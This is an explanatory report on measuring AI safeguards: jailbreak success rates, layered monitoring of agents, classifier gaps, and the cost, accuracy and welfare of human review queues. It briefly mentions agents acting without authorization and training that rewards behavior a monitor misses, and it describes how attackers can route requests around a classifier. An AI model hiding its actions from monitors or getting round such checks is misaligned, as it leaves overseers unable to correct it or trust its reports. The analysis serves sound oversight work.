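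What the 0% for Fable 5.1 means depends on the number of attempts. If there were 50 and all failed, the true success rate could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence. If there were 5,000, it would be below 0.1%. Fable 5.1 is the only model in the table with both adaptive and live results. Anvil could still extract its reasoning after about three times as many requests as before, so probably either real attackers were less persistent or less skilled than Anvil, or other protections stopped them first.

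A developer could create a control group by giving a new classifier to a random half of its accounts for a few weeks. Other protections would apply to both halves, so they could not explain a difference between them. But an attacker with hundreds of accounts would soon notice which ones still worked and send the difficult requests through those. The classifier would then look better than it was, unless the developer could recognize linked accounts and keep them in the same half. Deliberately leaving a known weakness open would also be hard to justify when the danger is a biological weapon. It would be easier to justify when the danger is distillation, or during a rollout that was going to take a few weeks anyway.

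Comparisons between companies do not show how well each one finds and repairs weaknesses. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes many models' results on the same private tests, which use attacks from public red-teaming competitions. In its chemical weapons test, a single attempt broke the safeguards 1.4% of the time for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The two models also differ in their training data, training methods and filters, which could explain the gap. Even at the lower rate, an attacker who makes many attempts could succeed.

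### People who review live traffic

Automated attackers find weaknesses before customers meet them. Once a product is in use, the companies also monitor what happens in it, and people deal with some of the cases that monitoring finds. At OpenAI, several automated stages come first. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four:

- probes that read the model's internal activity;
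- a model that reviews its behavior;
- an agent that investigates;
- a further automated investigation.

People respond after these stages. This system mainly covers OpenAI's internal traffic and looks for agents that act without authorization, so it shows how a company can organize review but does not measure protection against jailbreaks.

Because the stages run in sequence, people can find only the problems that every earlier stage passes on. If each of the four stages passed on 90% of the real problems it received, about 66 of every 100 would reach a person. OpenAI checks its monitors by auditing its current internal traffic and testing them on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

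OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats protecting products against misuse and monitoring internal use as separate tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors its models in most internal and external uses, and in all internal uses that involve tools.

Anthropic also uses software to select exchanges for closer inspection. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which classifiers that need little compute screen all traffic and send only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more. This takes a fortieth of the compute needed to run the second classifier on all traffic. The system refused 0.05% of production traffic, so at most that share was refused wrongly, but the figure doesn't show how many harmful exchanges the system missed. The researchers relied on more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming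 for evidence about misses.

People at Anthropic work on several other parts of the defence. The company's safeguards report of May 2025 lists monitoring after the event, threat intelligence and rapid response to new jailbreaks, alongside real-time classifiers and a bug bounty. *Building safeguards for Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a team with specialists in policy, enforcement, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. In *Security*, a list of its announcements, the company says its threat intelligence staff identified and disrupted malicious operations over the eight months to September 2026.

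These staff look for operations, which may involve many accounts and conversations. If they decide an operation is malicious, the company may close the accounts, which stops the attacker but does not change the model. To use that decision in training, someone would have to work out which responses were harmful and what Claude should have done instead. Sangfor's staff do similar work for each new kind of threat.

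Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the company gave two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, access to several versions of its classifiers. Through deliberate attacks, their red-teamers found weaknesses before and after release, and Anthropic's technical staff used the findings to strengthen the classifiers. Unlike reviewers of flagged outputs, the red-teamers could report harmful responses that the classifiers had let through.

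A developer may also have good reason not to use a monitor's verdicts directly as rewards. Training would then favor behavior that the monitor misses, making the monitor less useful. OpenAI treats this as a separate problem and discusses how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide what they do.

Reviewers who rely on classifiers to flag chats won't be shown the chats that the classifiers don't cover. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biological-weapons classifiers had not covered the contractor chats for eleven months, until April 2026.

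## The cost in human judgement

Software now does most of the searching for attacks. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 190 used automated attackers and 38 relied on people. Anthropic's Anvil took a day or two on questions that had taken bounty hunters weeks or months. Human attackers are still affordable for an occasional test, since the bounties in OpenAI's IH-Challenge experiment would have come to about $29,000.

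People still write the instructions for automated attackers, and the wording matters. Feffer and colleagues gave one attacker model 45 versions of its instructions and used it to make 22,500 attacks on five models. Instructions that included examples of harm were associated with higher attack success rates, and instructions that defined the harm with lower ones. One set of instructions can be used for thousands of attacks, but every response may need its own verdict, so generating more attacks means more judging. People audited 500 of the 4 million completions behind *Escaping Alignment*. Reading all 4 million at two minutes each would take 133,000 hours.

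### How many hours a review queue takes

The workload depends on four numbers:

hours = outputs × flag rate × minutes per verdict × reviewers per output ÷ 60

The flag rate is the share of outputs that the judge flags. When harm is rare, nearly all flags are false alarms.

A hypothetical chat service gives 10 million responses a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its judge catches 95% of the harmful ones (950) and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest (49,995). The review queue holds 50,945 responses, of which under 2% are harmful. With one reviewer per response and two minutes per verdict, reviewing the queue takes about 1,700 hours, or 212 eight-hour shifts, every day. If the developer cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.05%, the queue shrinks to about 5,950 responses and 200 hours, and still contains the 950 harmful ones. Catching the 50 missed responses would add less than two hours of review.

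Reviewing a training run takes far less work, because attacks lead to harmful responses much more often than ordinary customers' messages do. One employee would need about four hours to review the cinema chain's 125 flagged answers. A person doing the delegate's job in Lee and colleagues' experiment would have needed about 200 hours per run.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and these have a larger effect when harm is rare. Suppose each reviewer at the invented service is wrong 5% of the time. With the longer queue, they would correctly mark about 900 responses as harmful and wrongly mark 2,500 harmless ones, so almost three-quarters of their "harmful" verdicts would be mistakes. The developer could have two people read every response and a third settle disagreements, or send only the responses that the first reviewer marks as harmful to an expert, who takes ten minutes on each.

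| Arrangement | Hours a day with 0.5% false alarms | Hours a day with 0.05% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 1,698 | 198 |
| Two reviewers, and a third if they disagree | 3,558 | 416 |
| One reviewer, then an expert on responses marked harmful | 2,265 | 390 |
| An expert on every flagged response | 8,491 | 992 |

If the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the second arrangement cuts wrong verdicts in the longer queue from about 2,550 to 370. The third requires less human review, but the expert never sees the roughly 48 harmful responses that the first reviewers wrongly clear.

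In practice, reviewers' mistakes are correlated. On the difficult responses in *BabelSafe*, using the majority vote of ten reviewers raised agreement with the dataset's labels from 72.6% to only 82.7%. Ten independent reviewers with the same accuracy would have reached about 89%. Some responses probably mislead most people in the same way, and some of the labels may be wrong.

### Pay, time and cost per label

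Few studies of safety labeling report both what labelers were paid and how long they took. The most detailed recent figures come from Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* They paid six people to decide whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. The six gave about 8,150 verdicts on 5,000 comments in 26 paid hours, or one verdict every 11 seconds. Chatbot answers may take longer to judge, since they can run to hundreds of words and a typical comment in this study had 14.

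*LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection* (2025) had crowdworkers write captions and explanations for 2,000 memes, which is closer to giving a reason with each verdict. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) had crowdworkers label harmful posts about US elections, but labor costs limited them to about 1% of the posts. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) used two annotators with experience in AI safety to check test scenarios for AI agents, with a third reviewer for disagreements. *MRMR* (2025), which is unrelated to safety, gives an idea of how long specialists need to check an answer in their own field.

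| Source | What people judged | Pay per hour | Time | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hakimi and colleagues | Short comments | £9 (about $12) | 11 seconds per verdict | $0.083, with platform fee |
| *LLM-based Semantic Augmentation for Harmful Content Detection* | Memes, with written explanations | $11 | 3 minutes | $0.55 |
| *BabelSafe* | Prompts and responses, against a safety rule | $12 | – | – |
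| *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* | Election-related posts | $15 | – | – |
| *When Lower Privileges Suffice* | Test scenarios for AI agents | $8.53–9.18 | – | – |
| *MRMR* | Expert-level questions | About $7 | 10 minutes, plus 4 for a second check | About $1.60 |

If reviewers earn $15 an hour and take two minutes per verdict, the hypothetical service would pay about $25,500 a day to review the longer queue, or $27 for each harmful response in it. The shorter queue would cost about $3,000 a day, or $3 per harmful response.

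Hourly pay understates the cost, because some work turns out to be unusable. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a language study unrelated to safety, discarding unreliable crowdworkers' labels raised the cost from $41 to $93 per 100 usable labels. Local students ended up cheaper, at $69 per 100. The meme study kept the work of only 70 of its 300 crowdworkers.

None of these sources gives a pay rate for chemists or security specialists who review a model's answers. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that corporate professionals and recent graduates with advanced degrees now do AI-training work, so developers can probably find such reviewers.

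Labels from models cost far less than labels from people. In Hakimi and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 cost about $0.001 per comment, roughly an eightieth of the human price. Filters trained on 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels performed about as well as filters trained on 3,800 human labels when tested against human verdicts. With 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels, which still cost about a tenth as much as the 3,800 human labels, the filter beat the human-trained one for three of the four base models. The comparison of human and automatic labels is properly matched, but it covers hate speech filters and doesn't involve reinforcement learning. It suggests that human verdicts are worth buying mainly for testing and where the automatic judge is known to be weak.

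### Reviewing the cases where the judge is least sure

The most obvious way to reduce the number of human verdicts needed is to ask people only about cases the model is unsure about, but a model's confidence can be a poor guide to its mistakes. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, asked a language model to predict the rolls of 500 weighted dice from written descriptions. Its stated confidence averaged 91 out of 100 for dice it had no information about, and 15 for dice with the fullest descriptions, where its predictions were almost perfect.

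A small second model can learn to recognize a moderation model's likely mistakes from several signals. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained one on the probabilities of the moderation model's possible answers, its stated confidence, and whether it had called a case inconclusive. With GPT-4o-mini as the moderator, the second model sent 148 of about 900 verdicts to a person, compared with 331 for the best simple confidence rule.

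Bachar and colleagues put the total cost at $127 with no review, $132 with the confidence rule and $38 with the router. Their numbers imply about $0.54 per review and $0.85 per uncorrected error, so $38 can't be the router's full cost, because its 148 reviews alone would cost $80. Their formula already leaves out the errors that reviewers catch, but then subtracts the cost of those errors as well. Adding the cost of the reviews to that of the remaining errors gives roughly $120 for the router, $220 for the confidence rule and $127 for no review. The router is still much cheaper than the confidence rule, but it barely pays for itself. It would easily pay for itself if an error cost a hundred times as much as a review, as it might with weapons instructions.

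The judge can also be uncertain for two different reasons. It may have too little information to predict what people would decide, or people themselves may disagree. Another human verdict helps in the first case, but in the second it mostly adds one more opinion. Lail separated the two on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each with labels from 100 people. Requesting labels where the first kind of uncertainty was highest removed 83% more error per label than requesting them where total uncertainty was highest. However, the much simpler rule of choosing the items with the fewest labels so far did about as well.

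Hakimi and colleagues tried four methods for choosing which comments people should label, two of them based on uncertainty. None reliably beat choosing at random, though the comments had already passed through a topic filter, which may have left the methods little to improve. The case for selective review is therefore weaker than its popularity suggests, and a developer should compare any selection rule with random choice before relying on it.

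*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes two methods, Trust or Escalate and SCOPE, that guarantee a level of agreement with people on the verdicts the judge keeps. Both apply to choosing the better of two responses. Such guarantees also assume that new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and a jailbreak author has a strong incentive to produce cases that don't.

Reviewing only the cases a judge is unsure about misses its confident errors. In Hakimi and colleagues' experiment, filters trained on human labels made 2–14% of their errors with more than 90% confidence. The share was 11–30% for filters trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21–39% for those trained on Qwen3.5's. So a developer who saves money by training the judge on model labels may also make its errors harder to find. Reviewing cases on which several judges disagree also misses errors, because judges share many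 of their mistakes. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a partial remedy of favoring items with a high predicted chance of error but choosing 10% at random.

### Random and weighted audits

A random audit can reveal any kind of error, including those the judge makes confidently, but it finds rare harm very slowly. In the invented service, the judge passes 9.95 million responses, 50 of them harmful. A reviewer choosing at random would read about 199,000 responses on average to find each harmful one, which would take about 6,600 hours.

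Pinterest uses a more efficient kind of audit to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the audit chooses items at random but gives those with high risk scores and many views a better chance of selection. It then weights each result to cancel out that advantage, so an item with 20 times the usual chance of selection counts a twentieth as much in the average. This keeps the estimate unbiased even when the risk scores are poor, provided that every item has some chance of selection.

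Across three policy areas, using risk scores to choose the sample raised its share of violations 6- to 11-fold. But too strong a preference for high-risk items can backfire, and in a simulation it made the margin of error 2.9 times as wide as a moderate preference did. Even with an 11-fold gain, reviewers at the hypothetical service would read for about 600 hours to find each miss. Lee and colleagues' second judge narrowed the search far more, but only for harm that it recognized as doubtful.

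### Correcting the judge's average

If a developer only wants to know how often the defender gives harmful answers, a small human-labeled sample can correct the judge's figure:

estimate = judge's average on all outputs + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the sample

Each verdict is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Suppose the cinema chain's judge flags 12.5% of 100,000 answers. Employees label a random 200 of them and find 20 harmful. In that sample, the judge wrongly flagged 9 harmless answers and missed 4 harmful ones. The average difference between the human and judge verdicts is therefore (4 − 9)/200, or −2.5 percentage points, and adding it to the judge's 12.5% gives an estimate of 10%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.5% to 13.5%, compared with 5.8% to 14.2% using the 200 human labels alone. Getting the narrower interval from human labels alone would take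 about 80 more labels.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this method, called prediction-powered inference, is right on average for any sample size, but a single estimate can still be too imprecise to be useful. A random 1,000 of the invented service's responses would contain about five false alarms and probably no harmful responses. The estimate's margin of error would be about 0.44 percentage points either way, more than forty times the true rate of 0.01%, and the human labels alone would give a better estimate.

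*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a refinement that gives the judge's scores less weight when they add little. Its software requires at least 15 human labels because, with very few labels, the correction can do worse than using the human labels alone.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the judge's error rates and the true rate together, using human labels to exclude implausible error rates. On unsafe answers from a small chat model, this reduced the mean squared error by about 9% compared with existing methods. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence reduced it by more than 30% when labels were scarce. They also show that when failures are rare, a wrong assumption about false alarms distorts the result much more than one about misses. In an example from Dobi and colleagues,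 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, so about half of what it flags is harmless.

All of these corrections treat the human verdicts as true, so reviewers' errors carry over into the estimate. They also correct only the average, so a developer can use them to find out whether a training loop has made the defender safer, but not which individual responses received the wrong reward.

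### Delay

At Pinterest, human labeling took days to weeks, while a language model does the work in under 24 hours at about 95% lower cost. Staff still check part of each day's sample, and specialists review the most influential cases when the measured rate suddenly changes.

Such a delay matters little for a monthly report, but it can stop a training run. One person would need 40 minutes to give the 20 verdicts required at each step of Lee and colleagues' experiment. Twenty people could finish in two minutes, but the pauses would still add up to ten hours over 300 steps, and the reviewers would have to stay on call throughout. Collecting verdicts in batches avoids these pauses but makes the verdicts less current.

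### Strain on reviewers and privacy

Most of the evidence on working conditions comes from journalists and unions. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, reported on the people who helped make ChatGPT less toxic. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, found that Kenyan workers were still underpaid for AI training and moderation and were organizing through a Data Labelers Association. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes low wages, time pressure and a lack of mental health protections among data workers in the United States. An AFP report in Dawn, *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), describes similar conditions. These accounts show that the problem exists, but they don't measure how distress depends on the amount or kind of material people read.

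Reducing false alarms can make each shift harder because reviewers see a higher proportion of harmful responses. In the hypothetical service, a reviewer who reads 240 responses a day would see four or five harmful ones in the longer queue and about 38 in the shorter one. Both queues contain 950 harmful responses, but far fewer reviewers share the shorter one. A developer who improves the judge may therefore need to shorten shifts or rotate staff, which uses up some of the hours saved.

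Hakimi and colleagues warned their workers about the content, let them pause or leave without penalty, and did not tie pay to speed. The annotators for *When Lower Privileges Suffice* met regularly in person to reduce stress. Pinterest leaves bulk labeling to a model and reserves human review for trained staff. None of these teams reports whether its measures reduced distress, although giving people less to read must at least reduce their exposure.

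Reviewing real conversations also exposes customers' private information. Citing leaked documents, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contained sensitive personal information. Pinterest labels content without user identities, restricts access to the samples, and limits how long it keeps them. Removing a name offers less protection when the user describes an illness or a divorce in the chat. Conversations written by an attacker model avoid this problem, which is a good reason to use them for training and limit human review of live traffic to small audits.

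### Deference to automatic flags

A reviewer who knows that a machine has flagged a response may agree without reading the response carefully, which would defeat the purpose of the review. None of these studies measured how often this happens in safety review.

The simplest precaution is to hide the automatic verdict from reviewers. Hakimi and colleagues' crowdworkers labeled the comments from scratch and confirmed only 61% of those that GPT-5.2 had labeled hostile. An expert then judged 120 comments without seeing the crowd's labels and agreed with the crowd's majority label on 88.3% of them. *MRMR* used a weaker precaution, showing annotators an AI-written explanation with a warning that it might be wrong. Neither study compared reviewers who saw AI output with reviewers who didn't.

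Hiding the flag achieves little if reviewers know that every response in the queue was flagged. A developer could mix in unflagged responses, though reviewers would then have more to read. The developer should also add responses known to be harmful, because a queue full of false alarms encourages reviewers to clear responses by habit. In the invented service's longer queue, a reviewer who cleared every response without reading it would be right 98% of the time.
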